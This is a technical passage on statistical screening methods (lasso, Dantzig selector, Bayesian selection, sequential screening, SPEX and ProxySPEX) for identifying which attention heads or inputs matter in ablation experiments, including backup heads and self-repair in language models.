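Forward selection starts with no candidates. At each step it adds the candidate that most reduces the sum of squared errors, then refits all the chosen effects together. It stops when the best remaining candidate fails a significance test. Satterthwaite's scatter diagrams were an informal version of this procedure.

In the 64-head example, forward selection usually picks head 12, then head 13, and then head 50, whose estimated effect is by then five standard deviations from zero.

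The tuning constant is the significance level for entry, and the usual 5% is too lenient. After the three active heads have entered, each of the 61 inert heads has a 5% chance of passing the test, so the chance that at least one passes is about 96%. Dividing the 5% by the number of remaining candidates reduces this chance to about 5%, and in this example the active heads would still pass easily.

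Marley and Woods (2010), in *A comparison of design and model selection methods for supersaturated experiments*, tested forward selection at the 5% level in simulations. In the easiest setting, with 18 runs and 3 active factors among 22, forward selection found all three active factors but also declared an average of two inert ones active.

Forward selection never removes a head once it has entered the model, so early mistakes are harder to repair. Draguljić and colleagues say such methods can also go wrong when nothing is active. In *Analysis Methods for Supersaturated Design*, Li and Lin (2003) warn that stepwise regression and best-subset selection may be unsuitable for these designs.

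### The lasso and its penalty

The lasso estimates all the effects together. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} |\beta_j|,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the score the model predicts for run *i*. A larger λ makes the estimates smaller. The penalty for each extra unit of a coefficient is the same however small the coefficient is, so a candidate that explains too little ends up at exactly zero. A penalty on squared coefficients, as in ridge regression, fades near zero and leaves every candidate in the model.

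With orthogonal masks and a penalty that shrinks every active effect toward zero by *t* = 1.5, heads 12, 13 and 50 would get estimates of −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5. The experimenter can undo this shrinkage by refitting the selected heads with least squares.

Experimenters usually set λ by cross-validation. They divide the runs into, say, five parts, fit the model to four of them, predict the scores in the fifth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. They then choose the λ with the smallest prediction error. Han and colleagues compared this with three stricter rules, using 50 runs to screen 80 candidates, five of them active with fairly strong effects:

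| Rule for choosing λ | Candidates kept | Inactive ones kept | Active ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cross-validation error | 19.7 | 20% | 4% |
| Largest λ within one standard error of the lowest | 10.2 | 7% | 8% |
| Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | 50.5 | 61% | 2% |
| Extended BIC | 3.2 | under 1% | 42% |

For *n* runs, BIC adds a penalty of log *n* per coefficient to *n* times the logarithm of the mean squared error. With more candidates than runs, a large enough model can bring that error close to zero. The logarithm then falls without limit, and the penalty is too small to offset the fall. Extended BIC adds a second penalty that grows with the number of candidates, but here that penalty removed many of the active ones.

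Cross-validation keeps too many candidates because it chooses the penalty λ that predicts best, which is smaller than the one needed for support recovery. In the 64-head example, shrinking each of three effects by 1.5 adds about 1.7 to the mean squared prediction error, while noise contributes only 0.25. A smaller λ reduces this shrinkage, but it also lets in inert heads with small coefficients, which barely worsen the predictions. A model can therefore predict new ablations well even when most of the heads it lists as active are inert.

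Other penalties reduce the shrinkage. The SCAD penalty, for example, stops growing once a coefficient is large, so it does not shrink strong effects. Draguljić and colleagues cite an example in which SCAD did well on a supersaturated design. But in simulations by Han and colleagues, SCAD with its default tuning kept 29 of the 80 candidates from 50 runs, and 46 from 120 runs.

### How many runs the lasso needs

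The shrinkage also determines how many runs it takes to find exactly the right set. Suppose *k* of *m* candidates are active and there is no noise. The penalty leaves an amount *t* of each active effect unexplained. With random masks, these leftovers give an inert candidate an apparent effect with a standard deviation of about $t\sqrt{k/n}$. The largest of the *m* − *k* apparent effects is usually around $\sqrt{2\log(m-k)}$ standard deviations, using natural logarithms. The inert candidates stay out of the model only if this is smaller than *t*. Since *t* appears on both sides, it cancels, leaving

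$$n > 2k\log(m-k).$$

Martin Wainwright proved in 2009 that this threshold is sharp for random Gaussian masks, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. As the problem grows, the probability that the lasso recovers the exact set approaches one above the threshold and zero below it. For 3 active heads among 64, the threshold is 25 runs. Real masks have only two levels and 64 heads is a small problem, so the chance of success rises gradually with the number of runs, and 25 is only a guide.

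Noise raises the threshold. It adds 4σ²/*n* to the variance of each apparent effect, so the condition becomes roughly

$$n > 2\log(m-k)\left(k + \frac{4\sigma^2}{t^2}\right).$$

In the example, a penalty that takes 1 off each effect needs 33 runs, and one that takes off 1.5 needs 29. The penalty cannot be much larger, because every active effect has to exceed *t* with some margin and head 50's effect is only 2. With a noise standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, the penalty of 1.5 would need 84 runs.

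The threshold also rises almost in proportion to the number of active candidates. With nine active heads it is 73 runs, more than the 65 needed to test the heads one at a time. The threshold rises slowly with the total number of candidates, so the lasso saves the most runs on long lists. Finding 5 active candidates among 1,000 takes about 70 runs if there is little noise. This threshold is specific to the lasso, and trying every possible set of candidates can succeed with fewer runs where the computation is feasible.

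### The Dantzig selector and Bayesian selection

In symbols, the Dantzig selector solves

$$\min \sum_j |\beta_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_j \Big|\sum_i x_{ij}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\Big| \le \delta.$$

Here δ is the limit on any candidate's correlation with the residuals. For the 64 heads, it could correspond to an apparent effect of 0.6. The true effects satisfy this limit about 96% of the time. When they do, the absolute effects that the selector returns add up to at most 9, the true total for heads 12, 13 and 50.

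The Gauss–Dantzig version then drops coefficients below a second constant, γ, and refits the rest by least squares. Marley and Woods used BIC to choose δ, deliberately letting in too many factors, and then removed the surplus with γ. They like γ because it is easy to interpret as the smallest effect that counts, and someone who knows the system can often supply that value. If a head matters only when ablating it changes the score by at least 1, then γ is 0.5 when the levels are coded +1 and −1. The method tends to miss real effects near γ.

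Bayesian selection assigns each candidate a prior probability of being active. It also gives each candidate's coefficient a prior distribution, which is narrow around zero if the candidate is inactive and wide if it is active. Draguljić and colleagues sample possible sets of active effects using Gibbs sampling, a random walk that visits each set in proportion to its probability given the data. They report the effects in every set that is at least a third as probable as the most probable set.

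The widths of the two distributions take the place of a penalty. In an illustration by Draguljić and colleagues, the noise has standard deviation 1, a tenth of effects are active, and a coefficient counts as active if it is 17 or more. They choose standard deviations of 3 for inactive coefficients and 30 for active ones. A coefficient of 17 is then almost certainly active, and one of about 9 is equally likely to be active or inactive. Widening the second distribution to 300 raises this even point to about 11, which reduces false alarms but misses more of the smaller effects. The results can depend heavily on such choices. In some of their harder simulations, this kind of analysis classified almost everything as active.

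A Bayesian analysis can reveal ambiguity that the lasso may hide. In the six-run design for ten candidates, three different pairs explained the scores equally well. If the Bayesian analysis treats all candidates alike, it gives the three pairs the same probability. The lasso can't distinguish them either, because the absolute effects sum to 8 for each pair, but its output may show only one of them.

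### Different lists from the same data

Real experiments have the same kind of ambiguity. A data set from Williams, with 14 runs and 24 factors, is a common test case for these methods, and published analyses of it agree on only some of the factors.

*Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (Yu and Joseph, 2024) collects further examples. One experiment used 12 runs to study how seven factors affect the fatigue life of repaired castings. All the analyses included factor F, but they differed on the other effects. The original analysis selected D and F, which explained 59% of the variation. Hamada and Wu later replaced D with the interaction of F and G, and explained 89%. A version of the lasso that allows interactions selected the three effects from those models and eight others. It explained 100%, but a model with 11 effects and an intercept can fit any 12 measurements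 exactly.

Two published analyses of an 18-run blood glucose study with eight factors selected entirely different factors. Hamada and Wu's stepwise method selected effects of factors E and F, while a Bayesian analysis by Chipman and colleagues selected effects of B and H. The Bayesian model explained 86% of the variation, compared with 68% for the stepwise model. Yu and Joseph's own method also found mainly B and H, and explained 97% with eight effects. These results make B and H more plausible, but with 113 possible effects, a good fit to 18 runs is weak evidence for any particular list of effects.

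### What simulations found

Simulations can measure the errors directly, because the researcher knows which factors are active. Marley and Woods used three increasingly difficult designs, with 22 factors in 18 runs, 24 in 14 and 26 in 12. They varied the number and size of the active effects, assigned them to random columns with random signs, and simulated each setting 10,000 times with noise of standard deviation 1. The table shows the results of the Gauss–Dantzig selector with E(s²)-optimal designs. Each cell gives the share of active factors found, the share of inactive factors declared active, and how often the shortlist contained every active factor.

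| Active factors and their coefficients | 22 in 18 runs | 24 in 14 runs | 26 in 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, of size 5 | 100%, 1%, 100% | 98%, 3%, 97% | 89%, 6%, 82% |
| 4 or 5, of size 4 | 100%, 1%, 99% | 85%, 6%, 69% | 65%, 10%, 35% |
| 6, of size 3 | 93%, 2%, 77% | 61%, 9%, 20% | 43%, 11%, 4% |
| 9, of sizes 10, 8, 5, 3 and five of 2 | 73%, 6%, 8% | 53%, 14%, 0% | 44%, 15%, 0% |

Forward selection did much worse when runs were scarce. With three active factors and 12 runs, it found 66% of them instead of 89%. Marley and Woods also tried averaging over many small regression models, which nearly matched the Gauss–Dantzig selector with 18 runs but found only 67% of the active factors with 12. The choice between E(s²)-optimal and Bayesian D-optimal designs mattered much less.

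A common rule of thumb is to use at least three runs per active candidate. In the table, the shortlist was complete at most 35% of the time with fewer than three runs per active candidate, 69% or 77% of the time with about three, and at least 82% of the time with four or more. Three is therefore a bare minimum, and these designs had only about one to two candidates per run. Longer lists need more runs per active candidate, as the lasso threshold shows.

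When nine factors were active, the screens almost never found all of them. They found the two largest effects at least 93% of the time, even in 12 runs, but found only 23% of the smallest effects. A screen of a model with many moderately important heads may therefore still identify the few strongest.

In *The Use of Cross-Validation in the Analysis of Designed Experiments*, Weese, Smucker and Edwards (2025) used the same three design sizes to study how to tune the analysis. Statisticians had often warned against cross-validation in small designed experiments, and Draguljić and colleagues had found that it performed poorly. Weese and her co-authors simulated 250 sets of scores for each setting, with 3, 4, 6 or 9 active factors.

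The lasso tuned by five-fold cross-validation found the fewest active factors in every setting. Tuning it by leave-one-out cross-validation found the most, but also produced the most false alarms. Weese and colleagues recommend two other methods. The first uses leave-one-out cross-validation to choose the number of factors, then takes the best-fitting set of that size. The second, the Gauss-lasso, drops any lasso coefficient smaller than a tenth of the largest, refits the rest, and chooses λ by BIC.

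Five-fold cross-validation probably disturbs designs this small too much, because it removes two to four runs at a time. Han and colleagues also used it, but with at least 50 runs. In their tests, the lasso missed few strong effects and kept too many inert ones. Evidence about a tuning rule from 12 runs therefore may not hold at 50.

### Dropping candidates between rounds

All these methods analyse one fixed batch of runs. Sequential Supersaturated Screening, the method of Han and colleagues, divides the runs into rounds and drops candidates after each one. Each round has the same steps:

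1. Add new runs in proportion to the number of undecided candidates, for example one run for every two.
2. Fit a cross-validated lasso to all the runs so far, allowing the average score to differ between rounds.
3. Rank the undecided candidates by the size of their coefficients, find the largest gap in the ranking, and accept those above it.
4. Drop a set fraction of the lowest-ranked candidates. The fraction is smaller while there are fewer runs than candidates, to avoid dropping active ones too early.

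The search ends when no candidate is left undecided, when a round after the first accepts nothing new, or after ten rounds.

Han and colleagues illustrate this with 80 candidates, five of them active. The first round takes 40 runs, accepts the two strongest candidates and drops 64 inactive ones. That is far more than the planned third, because the lasso set most coefficients to zero and the rule drops all tied candidates. Fourteen candidates remain undecided, so the second round takes 7 runs, accepts two more active candidates and drops nine inactive ones. The third round takes 2 runs to decide the last three, accepting one and dropping two. The search finds exactly the five active candidates in 49 runs, whereas a single cross-validated lasso typically keeps about 19 candidates.

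When the candidates are tested by ablation, later rounds have the further advantage of disturbing the network less. Dropped heads can stay intact. Accepted heads stay at whichever level gives the higher score, so they also stay intact if ablating them lowers the score. In the second round of the example, a typical run would then ablate about 7 of 80 heads, compared with 40 in the first.

The average search is less accurate than the illustration. With five strong effects among 80 candidates, the method missed 14% of the active candidates, while the one-batch lasso with the same number of runs missed 3%. With weaker effects, the method missed 42% and the lasso missed 25%. But the method kept fewer inactive candidates, about 2% compared with the lasso's 20% when effects were strong, and about 4% compared with 16% when they were weaker. Even so, at a representative setting, only 30–44% of the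 final lists contained no inactive candidates when effects were strong, and only 8–14% when they were weak.

Han and colleagues accept more misses because they want to fit a detailed model to the shortlist afterwards. That model has 210 coefficients with 19 factors, but only 28 with 6. An experimenter who only wants to know which heads matter has less reason to accept the extra misses. Nineteen candidates fit into a 20-run Plackett–Burman design and five fit into 8 runs, so the lasso's extra false alarms would add only about 12 runs to a simple second stage.

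The method also saves more runs when the list is longer. The first stage took about 35 runs for 40 candidates, hardly fewer than testing each one separately, and about 106 for 200. The method did not adapt well to less sparse problems. When 12 of the 80 candidates were active, it still accepted only six or seven on average, although many of the added effects were tiny. On the groundwater model with eight real inputs, it found four of them at least 90% of the time and a fifth 43% of the time. It selected the three weakest about as rarely as the inert ones.

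It failed more seriously when most of the response came from interactions. The lasso cannot rank factors that matter only in combination, so the search stopped too early. Other ranking methods, including random forests, still missed 52% to 72% of the active factors when there were about as many runs as candidates.

### Controlling the errors

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2010, puts a limit on false alarms. The experimenter repeats the lasso on many random halves of the runs and keeps the candidates selected in at least a fraction π of them. If each fit selects *q* candidates on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

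$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)m}.$$

With 64 heads, five selections per fit and π = 0.9, the limit is about 0.5. This assumes that all the inert heads are equally likely to be selected and that the lasso does no worse than guessing.

Each repeated fit uses only part of the data, which reduces its power. With 32 runs, a fit to half the data uses 16, well below the threshold of 25 for the 64-head example. Han and colleagues tried stability selection with π = 0.6 on their 80 candidates. It kept less than 1% of the inactive candidates, but missed 21% of the active ones when effects were strong and 61% when they were weak.

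New runs give clearer evidence about a shortlist than the scores used to choose it. A candidate can make the list partly because noise exaggerated its effect, so a significance test on those same scores is too optimistic. Suppose the shortlist contains heads 12, 13 and 50 and three inert heads. Eight new runs in an orthogonal design, with all the other heads intact, estimate each effect with a standard deviation of 0.35. If the experimenter keeps only heads whose ablation lowers the score by an estimated 1 or more, the risk of dropping head 50 is about 0.2%, as is the risk of keeping any given inert head.

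These runs cannot reveal an active head that is missing from the shortlist. To check for one, the experimenter can draw a few new random masks of all 64 heads and compare the predicted scores with the measured ones. Leaving head 50 off the shortlist raises the typical prediction error from 0.5 to about 1.1. Including an inert head with an estimated effect of 0.2 raises it only to 0.51, so the test is good at detecting missing heads but nearly useless for finding inert heads on the shortlist.

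## When components back each other up or work only together

The fits in the last section predict a score by adding up separate effects, which gives wrong predictions when heads interact. Suppose heads 30 and 31 in the 64-head example are a backup pair, like the redundant heads in the first section. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the score, but ablating both lowers it by 5.

### A backup pair in each kind of screen

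One-at-a-time testing finds heads 12, 13 and 50 and misses the pair, however precise the measurements.

With eight groups of eight, heads 30 and 31 are in the fourth group, heads 25 to 32. Ablating that group lowers the score by 5, so all eight heads go forward to the second stage, where ablating each one separately changes nothing. The experimenter knows that some combination in the group matters, but not which. With random grouping, the two heads share a group only one time in nine, and otherwise the first stage does not reveal their effect.

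Splitting the group narrows the search until a split separates the pair. Ablating heads 29 to 32 together still causes the full drop of 5, but ablating either half alone, heads 29 and 30 or heads 31 and 32, changes nothing. Measuring both halves therefore reveals the interaction. Measuring only heads 29 and 30 and subtracting the result from 5 would attribute the whole drop to heads 31 and 32, and at the next split to head 32, which is inert.

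The 32-run design based on rows, columns and Latin squares has a different problem. Heads 30 and 31 are off together only in the run that ablates the fourth row, which scores 5 points lower. All eight heads in that row are off in this run and three others, so ablating any one of them seems to lower the score by an average of 1.25 points, and the design can't tell them apart. Two heads at random positions in the grid have only a 44% chance of being off together in at least one run.

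Random masks do better if they ablate enough heads. Suppose each head is ablated in a fraction *q* of the runs. Ablating head 30 matters only when head 31 is ablated too, so its average effect is a loss of 5*q*. With half the heads ablated, this gives a main effect of −2.5, and a joint fit to 32 runs can find both heads. The scatter from their interaction raises the standard deviation of each estimated effect from 0.18 to about 0.48, but effects of −2.5 are still easy to detect.

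When one head in twenty is off, the average loss is only 0.25. Both heads are off together in one run in 400, so a screen of 100 runs has a 78% chance of never including the only combination that matters.

### When either loss is enough

Now suppose that heads 30 and 31 work only together, so that ablating either one causes the full 5-point loss and also ablating the other adds no further loss. One-at-a-time testing finds both heads easily, but it overstates their joint importance because the two separate losses add up to 10 points.

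When two heads work only together, a search that splits groups and subtracts can miss one of them. Suppose heads 30 and 31 are such a pair. Ablating heads 29 to 32 causes a loss of 5, and so does ablating only heads 29 and 30. Subtracting leaves a loss of 0 for heads 31 and 32, so the experimenter drops head 31. Under random masks, ablating head 30 matters only when head 31 is intact, so it causes an average loss of 5(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that a mask ablates head 31. The table compares pairs that work only together with pairs that back each other up.

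| Measurement | Loss for a backup pair | Loss for a pair that works only together |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one head | 0 | 5 |
| Ablate both heads | 5 | 5 |
| Average effect of each head, half the heads off | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average effect of each head, one in twenty off | 0.25 | 4.75 |

With half the heads off, the main effects are the same whether heads 30 and 31 back each other up or work only together. The interaction distinguishes the two cases because its sign is opposite in each. A direct test also distinguishes them, and once both heads are on a shortlist it needs only three more runs: one with head 30 off, one with head 31 off and one with both off.

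### Self-repair in language models

Wang and colleagues (2022), who described the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, also found backup heads that take over when the name mover heads are ablated. They suspected that dropout was the cause, because this training technique randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

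One study used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. It ablated one whole attention layer at a time by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared the layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit while everything after it stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when later layers can respond to the ablation. If later layers only depended on the ablated one, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but in most layers it was smaller.

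Two responses partly compensated for the loss. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLP layers (the layers of neurons), which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. When middle layers were ablated, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 3 points would lower the logit by only about 0.9. McGrath and colleagues, who had originally wanted to automate ablation studies, warn that ranking parts by total effect distorts the picture of the intact network. Because the compensation is incomplete, however, ablation still reveals part of a layer's contribution.

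Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text from the models' training data rather than prompts about facts. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, the compensation exceeded the loss, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

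Some of this compensation involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, a language model divides the sum of all its components' outputs by a factor *S* proportional to the size of that sum. Ablating a head usually makes the sum smaller. The new factor *S*′ is then smaller too, which magnifies what is left. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

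where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head directly contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

The results depend on the type of ablation. For one head in a small Pythia model, among the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the ratio exceeded 1 for about 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it.

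Layers also correct each other when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the network's running total. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. In the models that did, it was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. Ablating a layer in these models would therefore also remove part of the correction, and the measured loss would understate what the layer had added.

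Real compensation is messier than in the example of heads 30 and 31, because it is partial, it varies from prompt to prompt, and some of it comes from a rescaling that affects every component at once. A search for a single component that backs up a head may therefore find nothing, even when ablating that head clearly understates its contribution.

### Ablating from the intact model and restoring from the ablated one

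A backup pair is easy to find by turning both heads off and then restoring one. Restoring either head 30 or head 31 brings back all 5 points, whereas restoring one head of the pair that works only together brings back nothing. Researchers who use activation patching call it noising when they start with the intact run and ablate parts of it. The reverse, denoising, starts with a run on the second prompt and restores the original values one part at a time.

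In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this difference to classify the connections between components. In an AND gate, the receiving component responds only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, the inputs contribute independently. The paper shows that noising recovers all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates.

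They tested this on a tiny transformer with two heads feeding one receiver, using three existing search methods. With noising, all three found both inputs of an AND gate. For the OR gate, a gradient-based method found neither input, since neither matters while the other is present. ACDC, a greedy search, found exactly one. It tries removing each connection in turn and leaves out those that seem unimportant, so once it has removed one input, the other becomes essential. Which one it finds depends on the search order. A third method, which learns a mask by optimisation, also found one, depending on its starting values. With denoising, the results for AND and OR were reversed.

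Chen and colleagues classified the connections in a real model by running each search with both noising and denoising. They labelled connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. They then checked the labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections to the same receiver. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one connection did little damage for OR gates. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

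The gates also matched what was already known about the task of completing "John gave a drink to". OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as we would expect if the heads back each other up, and AND gates joined heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, ordinary additive connections end up on only one list and look like AND gates. The researchers therefore kept the two lists equally long, which reduces the problem, but equal length is still an assumption. Partial compensation, which McGrath and colleagues measured, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three types.

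When the researchers removed everything found by searching in both directions, the model performed worse than when they removed what noising alone had found, so the combined search had missed fewer backups. Running only the parts on either list reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. The second direction may therefore add little for an experimenter who wants a list of parts sufficient for the behaviour, but one who wants every part that can produce it should use both.

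### The score as a sum over subsets

Testing every pair directly takes 2,016 runs for 64 heads, and larger combinations quickly become unmanageable. A search needs a way to describe all possible interactions without measuring each one. The Fourier expansion provides this. Let $s_j = +1$ if head *j* is intact and −1 if it is ablated. Any score that depends only on which heads are off can be written exactly as

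$$y = \sum_{T} F(T) \prod_{j \in T} s_j,$$

where the sum runs over all subsets *T* of the heads, including the empty one. A subset with one head gives a main effect, and ablating that head changes the score by −2*F* on average when half the others are off. A subset with two heads gives a pairwise interaction, and so on.

For the 64-head example with the backup pair, the expansion is

$$y = 4.25 + 2s_{12} + 1.5s_{13} + s_{50} + 1.25s_{30} + 1.25s_{31} - 1.25s_{30}s_{31}.$$

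With every head intact, the terms add up to 10. If heads 30 and 31 worked only together, the last term would be +1.25 and the constant would be 1.75, but the other terms would be the same. There are $2^{64}$ possible terms, about 18 billion billion, but only seven are non-zero.

Sparsity therefore helps with interactions as well as main effects. If the experimenter lists all 2,080 main effects and pairs and fits a lasso, the threshold from the last section suggests about 92 runs for six non-zero terms, ignoring noise. But the list soon becomes too long to handle, since 1,000 candidates have trillions of subsets of size five.

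### SPEX: finding interactions by decoding

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing every combination of candidates. It chooses masks that deliberately confound the terms, then separates them and identifies which candidates each large term contains.

SPEX gives each candidate a random label of eight binary digits and makes one run for each of the 256 possible labels. A run ablates every candidate whose label shares an odd number of 1s with the run's label, so a typical run ablates about half the candidates. A standard transform turns the 256 scores into 256 sums, each containing all the terms that share a combined label. With only seven large terms, there is about a 92% chance that no two fall into the same sum.

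To find out which term a sum contains, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with the states of certain candidates reversed. A term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the reversed candidates and otherwise stays the same, so each repeat shows whether that number is odd or even.

Suppose a sum contains only the term for head 12. The experimenter writes the head numbers in binary and reverses all heads with a 1 in the last digit, then all heads with a 1 in the second-last digit, and so on. The sum changes sign only for the third- and fourth-last digits, so the head's number is 1100 in binary, or 12. Seven repeats are enough to identify any single head from 1 to 64.

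These simple reversals fail for pairs. Heads 30 and 31 differ only in their last binary digit, so their joint term changes sign only when that digit is used, which makes it look the same as the term for head 1. SPEX therefore takes its reversals from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in communications, which can identify sets of several members even if noise has corrupted some of the answers. The procedure uses three independent sets of labels. Once it has identified a term using one set of labels, it can remove that term from the sums in the others, which often leaves a single large term where there were two.

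The number of runs is roughly $C\,2^b\,t\log n$ for *n* candidates. The researchers used *C* = 3 sets of labels, *b* = 8 digits per label, and *t* = 5, which is about the largest interaction the code can identify. At 100 candidates this takes about 20,000 runs, four times as many as testing each candidate and every pair. At 1,000 candidates it takes about 30,000 runs, compared with half a million for testing every pair. The method therefore saves runs when the list is long or when interactions involve more than two candidates. All the masks are fixed in advance, so the runs can happen in parallel.

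Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on words in film reviews and on words or sentences in passages that a model used to answer questions. They masked parts of each text and checked how well SPEX predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. For long texts, its predictions were up to about 20% better than those of methods that give each word or sentence a separate effect. In HotpotQA, one of the question-answering datasets, humans labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's strongest interactions matched these labels better than the strongest interactions from two methods that list all interactions. In a 128-sentence example, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

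They also tried to diagnose an error GPT-4o mini made on a variant of the trolley problem. In this variant, the runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Scoring each word separately pointed to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but masking words only shows which ones matter together, not where the model learned the association. In another case, image patches showing a dog and a basketball contributed more together than separately to the answer "A dog playing with a basketball".

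### ProxySPEX: reading interactions from trees

Twenty thousand runs are too many for most large models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this about tenfold, to around 2,000 for 100 candidates. It relies on the fact that when a combination has a large Fourier term, the smaller combinations inside it usually do too.

To measure this, they took the largest terms that SPEX had found, removed one member at a time from each, and checked whether the remaining subset was also among the largest terms. On 20 samples from film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of these subsets were. The backup pair has the same structure, since heads 30 and 31 each have their own term.

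This resembles strong heredity, which often fails in engineering experiments, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to. If five words matter only jointly, so that masking any one of them has the same effect as masking all five, the Fourier expansion has an equally large term for each non-empty subset of the five. The same is true if the five words back each other up. The high rate therefore partly results from averaging over masks that hide half the words, and doesn't mean that each word matters separately when the rest of the text is intact.

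ProxySPEX draws random masks, measures the model's output for each, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. A decision tree predicts the score through a series of yes/no checks on which candidates are off. Boosting adds many such trees, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree for the backup pair would first check whether head 30 is off. If so, it would check head 31, and predict a change of −5 only if both are off.

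The Fourier terms of a tree are calculated from the bottom up. When head 30 is off, the second question gives an average of −2.5 and a term of +2.5 for head 31. When head 30 is intact, both are zero. Averaging the two branches gives a constant of −1.25 and a term of +1.25 for head 31. Subtracting the "off" branch from the "intact" branch and halving the result gives +1.25 for head 30 and −1.25 for the pair. These are the values in the expansion above. The method adds up the terms from all the trees and keeps the largest. In two of the datasets, about 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full set.

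Butler and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets with between 60 and 512 candidates per input. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than a lasso with only main effects, depending on the number of runs. As runs were added, ProxySPEX kept improving after the lasso had stopped. With these smaller numbers of runs, SPEX matched the lasso only towards the upper end of the range. Fitting trees takes longer than decoding, so the saving in total time was about threefold for a small language model and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model.

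### Pruning heads and comparing training images

The same method works for attention heads. Butler and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, using 231 multiple-choice questions on US history. They took three layers at a time, or 96 heads, and measured accuracy on 120 of the questions under 5,000 random masks. They then used the fitted models to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned network on the other 111 questions. The heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen with the lasso at all three levels of pruning, in early, middle and late layers. These heads also did better than the best of 5,000 randomly chosen subsets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in later layers than in earlier ones.

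The comparison supports modelling interactions when the aim is to remove many heads at once. It is weaker evidence for small differences between methods, because an accuracy near 70% on 111 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The 5,000 runs were practical, taking about two and a half hours on one processor, but the screen was large. Ablating each of the 96 heads and every pair of them would have taken fewer runs (4,657), though it would have missed larger combinations and the effects that appear only when many heads are off.

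The ablation may also have created some of the interactions. After setting heads to zero, the researchers scaled up the layer's remaining output in proportion to the share of heads removed. Each intact head's contribution then depends on how many others in its layer are removed, even if the heads are otherwise independent.

For training data, Butler and colleagues reused 300,000 models that earlier researchers had trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled images. The score was the logit of a test image's correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. For 60 test images, they used ProxySPEX to look for training images whose joint influence differed from the sum of their separate influences. Some pairs were redundant, typically near-duplicates that resembled the test image. Other images helped more together than separately, sometimes because they came from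 different classes and helped define the boundary between them. The 300,000 models amount to six per training image, which is few for a search among more than a billion possible pairs, but far more than most experimenters could train. The evidence for these interactions is that they look sensible. A stronger test would be to retrain without the selected images and compare the result with the prediction.

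### How far the sparsity assumption goes

SPEX can fail if the response has many moderately large terms. ProxySPEX also needs the components in a large term to include smaller groups that have large terms of their own. In the heredity example, ablating either head 20 or head 21 alone lowers the score by 3, but ablating both leaves it unchanged. Apart from the constant, the only Fourier term is the one for the pair. A tree's first split is the one that most improves its predictions, and splitting on whether head 20 is ablated improves nothing. In a simulation by Butler and colleagues with ten random five-way interactions and no smaller terms, the trees predicted poorly. They also warn that if the trees don't match the model's outputs, the interactions read from them may not be the model's. Comparing the trees' predictions with the model's outputs on new masks can reveal the mismatch.

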